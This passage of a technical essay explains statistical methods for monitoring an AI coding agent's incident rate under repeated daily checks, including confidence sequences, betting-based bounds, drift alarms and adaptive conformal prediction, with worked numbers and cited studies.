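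The rule narrows the bound as if every quiet week added about 11% to the evidence collected so far, but the second week doubles the evidence and the fifty-third adds 2%. It also gives a holiday week with 50 labelled sessions the same weight as a normal week with 1,400. If the monitor stops detecting incidents, the weeks will look quiet and the bound will narrow because of the fault.

The rule doesn't narrow bounds for common incidents. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of finding no incidents in a week of 1,400 audited sessions is less than one in a million. So the coding company's bound would stay at its original width indefinitely, despite plenty of evidence for narrowing it.

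### Recomputing an ordinary interval at every look

The ordinary 95% interval for a rate is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Its width does depend on the evidence, but its 95% guarantee holds only at a single time fixed in advance. Each time staff recompute the interval, there is another chance that it will exclude the true rate.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out in 1969 how quickly such errors build up. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave these figures for equally spaced looks at accumulating data when nothing is really going on:

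| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false exclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Later simulations support the table. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated 20,000 trials with 100 looks each and found false positives in 37.6%. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) re-simulated the 1969 calculation for coin tosses, testing after every toss, and found false positives in about 17% of runs by 50 tosses and 26% by 150. These rates are somewhat lower than the table's, probably because a test on whole-number counts can rarely have a false positive rate of exactly 5%, and the actual rate is usually lower.

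*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting clinical trials, gives about 19% for five looks. This appears to be a mistake, because Pocock's table gives that figure for ten looks. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* also gives nearly 20% for ten.

According to Pocock's table, checking the coding agent's accumulating data daily for sixty days would produce a false exclusion about a third of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because if the first day has no incidents, the ordinary interval has zero width and immediately excludes 1%.

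A one-third chance of failure is still much better than the near-certain failure of sixty separate daily intervals, because successive looks at accumulating data share most of their sessions, so their errors overlap. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, tested separate intervals by simulating monthly checks on a mortgage model. The ordinary 95% interval for the last of 36 months contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time, but all 36 intervals did so in only 14% to 18% of simulated histories.

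The spacing of looks matters as well as their number. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation in which 1,479 looks produced a false-positive rate above 90%, compared with Pocock's 53% for 1,000 looks. The simulation's sample grew from a handful of survey respondents to 100 million, while a thousand equally spaced looks increase the data only a thousandfold. Each time the data multiply, the new observations outweigh the old ones and the estimate has another chance to move away from the true value. With unlimited looks, the bounds are certain to exclude the true value at some point.

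On a dashboard with many panels, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is even higher. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) tested ordinary intervals for 40 risk profiles that all sat exactly on a decision boundary. With a single look, at least one interval wrongly excluded the boundary 18.9% of the time. With 20 looks, the rate rose to 76.2%.

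If the company knows how many looks it will take, it can simply use a stricter level for each one. Pocock calculated that ten looks, each at the 1.06% level, keep the overall error at 5%, and that twenty looks need the 0.75% level. The twenty-look intervals are only about 36% wider than ordinary ones. For Xu's separate monthly intervals, dividing the 5% equally among the 36 months restored coverage to about 95% but made the intervals 50% to 70% wider.

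A live dashboard has no planned final check. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, warns that an interval for a fixed sample size does not justify checking repeatedly and stopping when the result looks favorable. Monitoring of this kind calls for confidence sequences, which are anytime-valid, meaning their bounds hold no matter when the checking stops.

### Pooling all the data

Pooling, which means estimating the rate from every labelled session since launch, can give a badly wrong answer even to someone who looks only once. If the rate never changes, pooling is the best method because it discards no data.

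On day 60 of the coding example, the pool contains 12,000 sessions and about 120 incidents, which gives an interval of 1.0% ± 0.18 points. By day 90, after a month at the higher rate, it contains 18,000 sessions and about 360 incidents. The interval is now 2.0% ± 0.20 points, but the current rate is 4%, so the error is about ten times the margin shown on the dashboard.

The interval accurately describes the average rate over those ninety days, which was 2%. A company that owed compensation for each incident might want that average, but an engineer deciding whether to roll back the update needs the current rate.

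The pool also recovers very slowly. The rate returns to 1% on day 91, but the extra 180 incidents stay in the total. The estimate drifts back toward 1%, but the interval narrows at the same time, so even without the later burst it would typically not include 1% again until more than eleven years after launch.

A Bayesian posterior with a fixed rate behaves the same way. The usual version starts from a prior for the rate and adds each day's incidents and harmless sessions to two running counts. With a flat prior, its 95% interval on day 90 is again about 2.0% ± 0.20 points. With 18,000 sessions in the counts, the interval depends heavily on the assumption of a fixed rate and hardly at all on the choice of prior.

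### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can fairly answer that this model is bad, which is no argument against Bayesian updating. A posterior is calibrated when its model is correct. If the rates of many deployments followed the prior and the data behaved as the model assumes, 95% posterior intervals would contain the true rate in 95% of deployments, however often staff looked at the data and whatever made them stop.

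This is consistent with Pocock's table because the two calculations average over different things. Pocock holds the true value fixed and asks how often repeated looks mislead, while the Bayesian calculation averages over all the true values the prior allows. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* lists it as a common mistake to read a posterior interval as if its guarantee held for a fixed true value.

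*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) simulated trials of a useless treatment with 20 looks at the data. A rule that stopped once the posterior probability of benefit passed 97.5% was wrong in 13.5% of trials, hardly better than the 14.8% for repeated ordinary tests. Raising the threshold until simulations showed an acceptable error rate reduced this to 2.0%, but it also reduced the chance of detecting a truly effective treatment from 93% to 69%.

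The same paper describes draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, issued in January 2026, that allows more than one reading. A trial's sponsor can calibrate a Bayesian threshold by simulation, or interpret the posterior directly if the parties agree that the prior accurately summarizes current belief. That agreement is difficult to reach for an AI monitor, because a developer and an outside auditor may well disagree about how likely the next model update is to make things worse.

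A Bayesian can also use a model that allows the rate to change. Suppose the coding company assumes a 1% chance each day that the rate jumps, and that a new rate could be anything up to 10%. The old rate is 1%, and on the first day after the update there are 8 incidents. The posterior probability that the rate has changed is then about 39%, and after a second day with 8 incidents it is about 99%. The estimated rate moves to the new level within days, while the estimate from the fixed-rate model is still far below it a month later.

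Banerjee and Raju use a more elaborate model of this kind. It has slowly changing risk states for a system's data, hardware and models, and a separate fast-changing state for its current interactions, so ordinary variation need not be treated as a lasting change. They prove results about false alarms and detection delay, each under its own stated assumptions.

The results depend heavily on those assumptions. The simple change-point model above treats incidents as independent, so on day 120 it would assign near certainty to a lasting change, even though the cause was one customer's script. I think the Bayesian reply successfully defends the method, but the company still has to compare its posterior intervals with what happened.

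### Rolling windows

A rolling window keeps only the last W days of data, so n in the ordinary formula stays at 200W once the window is full. W days after a change, the estimate no longer uses any data from before it.

A short window is noisy and a long one is stale. For the coding agent, with incidents at their expected numbers, the trade looks like this:

| Window | Margin at a 1% rate | How long the interval misses the new 4% rate |
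|---|---|---|
| 7 days | ± 0.52 points | 4 days |
| 14 days | ± 0.37 points | 10 days |
| 30 days | ± 0.25 points | 25 days |
| 60 days | ± 0.18 points | All 30 days |

The seven-day window looks best here because the rate quadrupled. It would be nearly useless for detecting a rise from 1% to 1.3%, which is well within its margin of error.

If the rate drifts steadily by d points per day, the best window length balances sampling error against lag. For a window of W days, the standard error is about 0.70/√W points, and the window's average lags the current rate by about Wd/2 points. Minimizing the sum of the squares of these two errors gives W³ = 0.99/d². The best window is therefore about 21 days if the rate rises by 0.01 points a day, and about 7 days if it rises by 0.05. But the company would have to know the drift to choose the window, and the drift is part of what it wants to learn.

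Anyone who uses a sliding window implicitly assumes that nothing changed inside it and that data outside it is worthless. On days 120 to 122, the 60 incidents from the customer's script raise a 30-day window's estimate from about 1% to 2%. The estimate stays there for weeks, then drops on days 150 to 152 only because the burst has left the window. Someone watching the trend might credit the drop to whatever fix the company shipped that week.

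Long windows can hide this staleness for months. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that payment companies often evaluate fraud models over windows of 120 days or more, and that these conventions have no known error rates. On day 90, a 120-day window would pool all the data on the coding agent.

### Discounting old data

Exponential discounting lowers the weight of data gradually as they age, instead of dropping them at a cutoff. Data that are *a* days old get a weight of ρᵃ, where ρ is a daily factor slightly below 1. With ρ = 0.95, two-week-old data count about half as much as today's.

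The margin depends on the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Over a long deployment, this approaches (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) days, or 39 days for ρ = 0.95. The coding company would have the equivalent of 7,800 sessions and a margin of about ± 0.22 points at a 1% rate. Discounting responds to a change in the rate sooner than a 39-day window does, because the newest days weigh most, but the old rate's influence takes longer to disappear completely.

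With expected incident counts, the rules give these intervals:

| Rule | Day 60 (true rate 1%) | Day 75 (4%) | Day 90 (4%) | Day 119 (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | 1.0 ± 0.18 | 1.6 ± 0.20 | 2.0 ± 0.20 | 1.8 ± 0.17 |
| 7-day window | 1.0 ± 0.52 | 4.0 ± 1.03 | 4.0 ± 1.03 | 1.0 ± 0.52 |
| 30-day window | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 2.5 ± 0.40 | 4.0 ± 0.50 | 1.1 ± 0.26 |
| Daily factor 0.95 | 1.0 ± 0.23 | 2.6 ± 0.36 | 3.4 ± 0.41 | 1.5 ± 0.27 |

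The discounted interval excludes the true rate on three of the four days. Its margin allows for chance variation in the counts but not for the old data still in the average.

Bayesian forecasters use a similar method called a forgetting factor. Before adding each day's results, they multiply both running counts by 0.95. The estimate is almost the same as the discounted average, but the counts settle at 20 days' worth of sessions instead of 39, so the margin is about ±0.31 points, compared with ±0.22 for the discounted average. The extra width allows for the rate having changed since the data came in. It helps with slow drift but isn't enough for a fourfold jump. On day 90, the upper end of the interval is still slightly below 4%.

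The two versions differ more when labels stop arriving. In a discounted average, all the weights then shrink together, so neither the estimate nor its margin changes. With a forgetting factor, the counts shrink, so the margin grows from 0.31 to about 0.67 points after 30 days without labels. It should grow, because the company has learned nothing new for a month. Solozobov builds a similar decay into a score for how well the available evidence supports a decision. In his simulation of fraud monitoring, the score fell to 0.418 after 60 days even when nothing had drifted, below his suggested minimum of 0.5.

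Discounting also works for forecast bands, where it comes with a proof. The company gives recent days more weight when it computes the quantile in split conformal prediction. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) restates the guarantee, which comes from work by Barber and colleagues:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ (normalized weight of case i × distance for case i)

The distance measures how much the joint distribution of the data would change if old case i and the new case swapped places. It ranges from 0, when the swap makes no difference, to at most 1. Without any shift, the loss is therefore zero whatever the weights. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the loss is small when drift is slow, or when plenty of data has arrived since the last abrupt change.

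"Plenty" can mean a long wait. In the worst case, every day before the update has a distance of 1, and the possible loss of coverage equals the share of weight on those days. With ρ = 0.95, that share is about 46% after two weeks and 21% after 29 days, so a band with a 90% target is guaranteed only about 44% and 69% coverage.

A smaller daily factor ρ discounts old data faster, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that weighting reduces the effective sample size. The unseen new day has a normalized weight of at least 1 − ρ. If ρ is below 0.9, this weight exceeds 10% and the remaining weight can't reach the 90% quantile, so a 90% band is always infinitely wide.

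### When a simple rule is good enough

An ordinary interval is good enough for a single scheduled reading under steady conditions. Xu's last-month coverage of 94% to 96% supports this, and so does *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, where one planned test at the end of the trial gave 5.1% false positives.

Simple rules also work when a decision depends only on large changes. Suppose the coding company would roll back an update only if the seven-day estimate reached 3%. If the true rate stayed at 1%, the chance that any daily check in a year would trigger a rollback would be below one in 100,000, so the company could safely check every day. After the update, the estimate would typically reach 3% on the fifth day. With a threshold of 1.5%, the same window would raise a false alarm on about 5% of days when the true rate was still 1%, and the company would need a more careful method.

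A familiar threshold offers no such assurance if nobody has measured its error rate. Xu tested two that are standard in credit risk. One tracks AUC, which measures how well a model's scores rank outcomes, and the other tracks the population stability index, which measures how far the distribution of scores has moved. In simulated histories where the relationship between scores and outcomes never changed, the AUC rule raised an alarm at least 99.75% of the time and the stability index rule did so every time. The mix of loans did vary in these simulations, so the index was detecting a real change, but it couldn't be used to tell whether the model still worked.

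Real mortgage data suggest why. Xu took the loans and the number of early repayments in each month as given, then simulated which loans would be repaid early if the relationship between scores and early repayment stayed fixed. The simulation reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in AUC for a regularly retrained model during the main study period, and 70% in later data held back for testing. Most of the movement in AUC would therefore probably have appeared even if the relationship had not changed.

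## Narrowing bounds that are checked every day

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each look at the data. In a 95% sequence, the chance that any of the intervals ever misses the true value is at most 5%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967. Staff can look after every label and stop or continue for any reason, and the width still goes to zero as labels accumulate. The coding company could therefore narrow its bound every morning without the errors that build up when people keep rechecking an ordinary interval.

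### Splitting the error budget

The simplest confidence sequence gives each look its own share of the permitted error. If the shares add up to 5%, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most 5%, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. There is no last look, so there must be infinitely many shares with a finite sum. One choice is to give look number t a share of 5%/(t(t + 1)). These shares add up to 5%, because 1/(t(t + 1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), which makes the fractions 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + ... add up to 1.

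Each look then needs an interval that is valid at its own share. Hoeffding's inequality gives one for any outcomes between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. With n labels and an error share of a, the half-width is

√(ln(2/a) / (2n))

On day 60 of the coding example, the company has 12,000 labels and about 120 incidents. The ordinary 95% interval is 1.0% ± 0.18 points. Hoeffding's interval for a single planned look is ± 1.2 points. If the company looks after every label, the error share for the 12,000th look is about 3.5 in ten billion, which widens the interval to ± 3.1 points. The interval then runs from 0 to 4.1%, so it still doesn't rule out the 4% rate that follows the update.

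Looking less often helps a little. With one look a day, the sixtieth look has a share of 5%/(60 × 61), and the half-width is 2.2 points. The choice of shares matters too. If the company used half of its remaining budget each day, the half-width would never fall below 4.2 points. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) reports simulations in which bounds stopped shrinking when the shares halved at each look, but kept shrinking when the shares fell in proportion to 1/t².

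Most of the excess width comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest variance that outcomes between 0 and 1 can have. That variance occurs at a rate of 50% and is 25 times the variance at 1%. If the company keeps the daily shares but uses an exact binomial interval at each look, the bound on day 60 is 0.65% to 1.46%, or about ± 0.40 points.

### Betting against a claimed rate

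Adding up the errors of separate looks is wasteful because successive looks share most of their data. A neater construction, which starts with an imagined gambler, avoids this waste and also works for outcomes that aren't simply yes or no.

Suppose someone claims that the incident rate is 1%, and a gambler thinks it is 4%. She starts with $1 and bets on each session before reviewers label it, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. Each bet multiplies her money by 4 if the session is an incident (4%/1%) and by about 0.97 if it isn't (96%/99%). If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × (0.96/0.99), which is exactly 1, so she cannot expect to make money.

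In general, each session multiplies her wealth by

1 + λ(x − m)

where x is 1 for an incident and 0 otherwise, m is the claimed rate, and λ is her stake. She may change λ as often as she likes, as long as she sets it before seeing x and never risks more than she has. If m is the true rate, the average multiplier is still 1.

If the claim is true, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. For α = 5%, the threshold is $20. To see why the inequality holds, imagine that she stops playing as soon as she has $20. No stopping rule can beat fair odds, so her average wealth is still at most $1. Her wealth is never negative, so if she reached $20 more than 5% of the time, those wins alone would push the average above $1. The inequality is useful for a dashboard because it covers every look at once.

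If the claim is false, a gambler who bets sensibly makes a lot of money. On a day with 8 incidents among 200 sessions, the bets described above turn $1 into about $178, which is enough to reject the claimed incident rate of 1%.

A confidence sequence comes from imagining a separate gambler betting against each possible rate. The bound contains all the rates whose gamblers have not reached $20. The gambler betting against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The number of other gamblers doesn't matter, because ruling out a false rate is not an error. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed this approach in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020).

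The gamblers don't know the true rate, so they don't know what to bet on. One solution is for each of them to divide her dollar evenly among bets on all the alternative rates from 0 to 100%. After n sessions with k incidents, the wealth of the gambler betting against rate m is then

1 / ((n + 1) × P)

where P is the binomial chance of exactly k incidents in n sessions at rate m. A rate therefore stays in the 95% bound as long as P is greater than 0.05/(n + 1), which anyone can check in a spreadsheet. With 120 incidents in 12,000 sessions, P has to be above about 4.2 in a million, and the bound is 0.66% to 1.44%.

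If the company is fairly sure that the rate is below 10%, the gamblers can put all their money on alternatives in that range, which narrows the bound to between 0.70% and 1.37%. If the company were wrong about the 10%, the bound would be wider, but the 95% guarantee would still hold because it applies to any bets the gamblers place.

| Method | Half-width after 12,000 labels | Valid at which looks |
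|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 0.18 points | One planned look |
| Hoeffding | 1.2 | One planned look |
| Hoeffding, budget split over every label | 3.1 | Every label |
| Howard and colleagues' closed-form bound | 1.9 | Every label |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.46 | Every label |
| Exact binomial, budget split over days | 0.40 | Every day |
| Betting on all alternative rates | 0.39 | Every label |
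| Betting on rates below 10% | 0.34 | Every label |

The closed-form bound in the table also allows for the largest possible variance, but it splits the budget over stretches of data that double in length. The 12,000th label falls in only the fourteenth stretch, so its share of the budget is much larger. An empirical-Bernstein bound uses the variance seen so far instead of the largest possible variance.

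The table assumes that the company has seen some incidents. If it has seen none, it can check every day without raising its upper limit. A gambler testing a rate m who stakes everything on "no incident" multiplies her money by 1/(1 − m) at each harmless session and goes bankrupt at the first incident. After N harmless sessions, such gamblers have refuted every rate above about 3/N. This is the rule of three, which is therefore already anytime-valid as an upper limit until the first incident. To keep some money after an incident, each gambler can put half of hers in the spread-out bets, which raises the limit only from 3/N to 3.7/N.

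### What the bound covers when the rate drifts

The binomial and betting bounds in the table assume the incident rate is fixed. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out this limitation of betting and use an empirical-Bernstein bound from Howard and colleagues for changing conditions. That bound doesn't require a fixed rate or independent outcomes, but it covers the running average of the rate over all sessions so far.

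On day 90, after a month at 4%, the running average is 2.0% and the empirical-Bernstein bound is about 1.5% to 2.5%. The current rate is far outside that range, just as with pooled data. Anytime validity protects the company against the errors that come from checking the bound repeatedly, but it doesn't make old data relevant to the current rate.

The company can fix this by starting a new sequence on a date it picks without looking at the labels, such as the day of the model update. The new bound is very wide at first. After five days at the new rate, with 40 incidents in 1,000 sessions, the betting bound is about 2.4% to 6.2%, which excludes the old rate and contains the new one.

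One common shortcut is to keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit the company has ever seen. This also depends on a fixed rate, because a refuted rate then stays refuted. If the rate can change, the old limits may exclude the new rate, so the company has to let the bound move.

### Turning the bound into an alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas use these bounds to decide when a deployed model has got worse. They compute an upper bound on the model's error rate from labelled data collected before deployment, then an anytime-valid lower bound on its error rate in use. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. If the two bounds have error probabilities of 2.5% each, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Changes in the data that raise the error rate by no more than the tolerance count as harmless.

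In the coding example, days 1 to 60 can serve as the earlier data. They give an upper bound of about 1.2% on the incident rate, so with a tolerance of one percentage point, the limit is 2.2%. If the company starts a new lower bound on the day of the update and incidents arrive at their expected rate, the alarm goes off on the fifth day. If it counts from launch instead, the alarm never goes off, because the running average reaches only 2.0% before the rate falls again.

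In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, then fed it corrupted ones in batches of 50. They set an alarm to detect a 10% increase in the error rate. Only one of the corruptions they tried, moving the digit within the image, triggered the alarm consistently, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. In another experiment, the classifier produced sets of possible labels, which are the equivalent of a forecast band, and the alarm was set to detect a five-point drop in their coverage. It went off consistently only with the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog. A company could monitor its own forecast band in the same way, by counting each miss as an error.

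The company won't always know when conditions changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy, which is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any test rejects. This gives a weaker guarantee. If a new test starts each day and each has a 5% error probability, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 days, but a false alarm will come eventually.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a test of whether the risk has stayed within a limit at every step, so a violation in one month counts even if the average over the year is within the limit. The test tracks the wealth of a hypothetical gambler who bets that the limit has been exceeded. Once that wealth reaches 1/δ, the test raises an alarm, and staff can conclude that the risk exceeded the limit at some point. The chance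 of a false alarm is at most δ, even if outcomes are not independent.

A gambler can lose her money while conditions are good. Someone who always bets on 4% against a claimed 1% loses about 96% of her wealth on a typical calm day. After sixty calm days, she has so little left that she'd need about 39 days at the higher rate to reach $20, but in the example the higher rate lasts only 30. Timans and colleagues prove a version of this, in which the worst-case delay grows with the length of the calm period before the change.

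Their staking rule largely avoids the problem. The gambler bets nothing while the average loss she has seen is below the limit, and her stake grows as the average rises above it:

λ = (average − limit) / (variance + (average − limit)²)

with a cap that keeps her from losing too much at once. For this to work quickly, the average has to cover a recent window. Suppose the coding company sets the limit at 2% and δ at 5%. If the average covers all the data since launch, it does not exceed 2% at any time during the bad month, so she never bets. If it covers the last seven days, she starts betting on the fourth day after the update and, with incidents at their expected numbers, raises the alarm on the seventh. The false-alarm guarantee holds with any window as long as the window only determines her stake, because stakes may depend on past data in any way. It would not hold if she also erased old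 losses from her wealth.

Timans and colleagues tested several alarms on a stream of photographs into which they mixed more and more pictures of house numbers. A detector was supposed to flag the house numbers as outliers, and the alarms watched its error rate at many different flagging thresholds. The limit and the permitted false-alarm probability were both 10%. With one label per step, they found:

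| Alarm | Window | Average delay (steps) | Thresholds with too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate above the limit | None | 408 | 4% |
| Average error rate above the limit | 50 steps | 77 | 71% |
| Betting | None | 563 | 0% |
| Betting | 50 steps | 349 | 0% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 50 steps | 833 | 0% |

The simple average with a short window is by far the fastest, but most of its alarms are hard to trust. Betting takes more than four times as long, but its guarantee holds. More labels reduce the delay considerably. With ten labels per step and the same window, betting took 176 steps on average. The delay also depends on the size of the change. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay shrinks as the increase in the model's loss grows.

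### Adding machine labels

Since labels are the bottleneck, it is tempting to let another model produce them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many machine labels while keeping the false-alarm guarantee. At each step, their estimate of the risk is

η × (average machine-labelled loss on the unreviewed cases) + (average true loss − η × average machine-labelled loss, both on the reviewed cases)

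The part in the second pair of brackets measures how wrong the machine labels are on cases where the truth is known and corrects for it, so the estimate is right on average however bad the machine labels are. The factor η sets how much weight the machine labels get. The method chooses η from earlier data and makes it larger when machine labels and true labels tend to agree. The estimates then go into the same kind of alarm as Podkopaev and Ramdas's, so the running average must again cross the limit to set it off.

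In the experiments, each step had one true label and 15 machine labels. In one test, a small language model answered questions, which were harder from step 200 on. The true running risk crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm that used both kinds of label went off at around step 500, and the alarm that used only true labels went off at around step 530. In an image classification test, the risk crossed the limit at step 600, and the same two alarms went off at about steps 760 and 800. A method that used only machine labels raised no alarm in that test. When nothing was wrong, the rate of false alarms stayed below its target throughout.

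So fifteen extra machine labels per true label shortened the delay by about an eighth in one case and a fifth in the other. The alarm also came earlier with better labelling models. With a fixed η, it came at step 528 on average with the weakest model and at step 461 with GPT-4.1. Choosing η from the data reduced these averages to 509 and 450.

The gain would be smaller for the coding company. Most of its monitor's flags are false, so the correlation between flags and incidents is weak. Even with the best choice of η, using the flags as machine labels for all 10,000 daily sessions, along with the 200 random audits, would reduce the typical error of the estimate by only about 6%. Sampling flagged and unflagged sessions separately, with 100 labels for each group, would reduce the error by about a third. If the monitor's false positive rate were 0.5% instead of 4.24%, machine labels would reduce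 the error by about 28%. Prediction-powered monitoring helps most when the monitor rarely flags harmless cases, and a company can estimate the benefit from its existing labels before building anything.

### A monitor that needs three numbers

Some of these methods need almost no memory, even on a long deployment. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that stores three numbers however long it runs. Here "alignment" means how well a probabilistic model predicts the behaviour of a real system, and has nothing to do with an AI's values. The algorithm scores each prediction against what happened and maintains an anytime-valid interval for the average expected score.

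The same algorithm works for incidents if the score is 1 for an incident and 0 otherwise. The three numbers are the count of sessions t, the average so far, and N, which is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome and the average before it. The half-width is

(√(2.13 N g + 1.76 g²) + 1.33 g) / t, where g = 2 ln(π ln(N)/√6) + ln(2/δ)

For 120 incidents in 12,000 sessions and δ = 5%, N is about 119 and the half-width is 0.45 points. Anyone who implements this formula should replace ln(N) with 1 + ln(N), as in Howard and colleagues' general formula, from which this one comes. Without the 1, the formula fails before the first incident, because N starts at 1 and ln(1) is zero. The corrected half-width is 0.46 points, the figure in the table above.

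Henzinger and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated systems from a standard benchmark suite. Even when each prediction covered a million possible outcomes, an update took about 260 microseconds. They also built a version that compares two models on the same stream, and a few hundred observations were often enough to show which was better. A company considering a new monitor could use this version to compare the old and new monitors' risk scores on the same audited sessions.

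### Are these bounds too wide to use?

Protection against daily checking widens the bounds, and how much depends on the method. Hoeffding's bound with a split budget is too wide, but width is less of a problem for the variance-adaptive and betting versions. Howard and colleagues found that one of their bounds stayed within twice the width of the ordinary interval while the amount of data grew a hundred-thousandfold. In the coding example, the best betting bound is 1.9 times as wide as the ordinary interval. The ordinary interval of ± 0.18 points isn't valid for people who check every day, because over sixty days of checks it would wrongly exclude the true value at least once about a third of the time.

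Some of the remaining width comes from two guarantees that a company may not need, which Mathis and Waudby-Smith identify in *Confidence Horizons* (2026). Most confidence sequences stay valid forever, and they are exactly valid even for small samples, whereas the ordinary interval is only approximately valid for large ones. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives up the small-sample guarantee to get intervals whose width depends on the variance of the data in the same way as an ordinary interval's. *Confidence Horizons* also gives up validity after a planned end date. If the coding company checks whenever it likes between day 10 and day 60, and never afterwards, the simplest version needs about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. That makes the interval ± 0.25 points on day 60.

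The large-sample approximation is weakest where incidents are rare, because its accuracy depends on the number of incidents rather than sessions. By day 10 the company has 2,000 labels but only about 20 incidents. A cautious company would start the window later or use the betting bound until then.

How much the extra width matters depends on the decision. Any bound narrower than half a point is enough to tell a 1% rate from a 4% rate, but smaller differences need narrower bounds. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the company wants to rule out 1.3%. If the number of incidents matches expectations, the company can do this with the ordinary interval after about three weeks of audits, provided it looks only once. It needs about six weeks with the bound that has a planned end date, and about thirteen with the betting bound.

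## Letting hits and misses set the width: adaptive conformal inference

Confidence sequences let the coding company check its incident rate every day. The dashboard's other figure, the 90% band for tomorrow's number of incidents, needs a different method. Split conformal prediction can set that band while conditions stay the same. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, also works when conditions change. It computes the band as split conformal prediction does, but uses hits and misses to adjust how cautious the band is.

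### The update rule

ACI keeps the target miss rate α fixed and adds a working miss rate, α_t, that changes from day to day. It usually starts at α. Each day has three steps:

1. Issue the split conformal band at level 1 − α_t.
2. Observe the outcome. Set err_t to 1 if it falls outside the band (a miss) and to 0 if it falls inside (a hit).
3. Set the working miss rate for the next day: α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

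The step size γ controls how far the level α_t moves. At a 90% target, a hit raises α_t by 0.1γ, which tends to narrow the band, and a miss lowers α_t by 0.9γ, which tends to widen it.

Suppose the coding company uses γ = 0.05 in the calm period, and its calibration set is large enough to match the true chances for a calm day. Five days might go like this:

| Day | α_t | Level | Band | Incidents | Result |
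|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90.0% | 0 to 4 | 2 | Hit |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% | 0 to 4 | 5 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94.0% | 0 to 4 | 6 | Miss |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | 0 to 6 | 3 | Hit |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98.0% | 0 to 5 | 1 | Hit |

The miss on day 2 doesn't change the band, because "0 to 4" covers 94.8% of calm days, which is enough for the new 94% level. The next miss raises the level to 98.5%, and the band widens by two incidents in one step. Another miss on day 4 would have made α_t negative, which means a level above 100%. No band can cover more than 100% of days, so ACI issues an unlimited band in that case.

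If conditions stay calm, α_t eventually fluctuates around 0.14, where the band switches between "0 to 3" and "0 to 4". The narrower band misses on 14.2% of days and the wider one on 5.2%. ACI uses the narrower one on slightly more than half of days, so the miss rate averages 10%, which no fixed band of whole numbers could achieve.

A common variant skips the working miss rate and moves the top of the band directly. If q_t is the highest score that the band allows, the rule is

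q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α)

where η is a step size in the same units as the score. With η = 1 incident, a miss raises the limit by 0.9 incidents and a hit lowers it by 0.1. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, call this quantile tracking, and show that ACI is the same rule applied to ranks. It tracks where each new score falls among past scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

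ACI can issue unlimited or empty bands. The direct version climbs one step at a time and never becomes infinite, but its long-run guarantee depends on B, the largest possible score. For scores between 0 and B, the average miss rate after T updates is within (B + η)/(ηT) of the target. With η = 1 and daily counts that never exceed 30, this gap is at most 8.5 percentage points after a year. If counts could reach 200, the limit rises to 55 points. The company can run the rule without knowing B, but it can't tell how good the guarantee is.

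### Why the average miss rate approaches the target

The proof for ACI takes a few lines. First, α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When α_t is below 0, the band is infinitely wide and can't miss, so the next update raises α_t. When α_t is above 1, the band is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers it. Each update moves α_t by less than γ, so α_t can't go more than γ below 0 or above 1.

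Next, add up the first T updates:

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses)

Rearranging gives

number of misses / T − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT)

Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the right-hand side can't be larger in size than

(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (γT)

This bound goes to zero as T grows, so the average miss rate approaches α.

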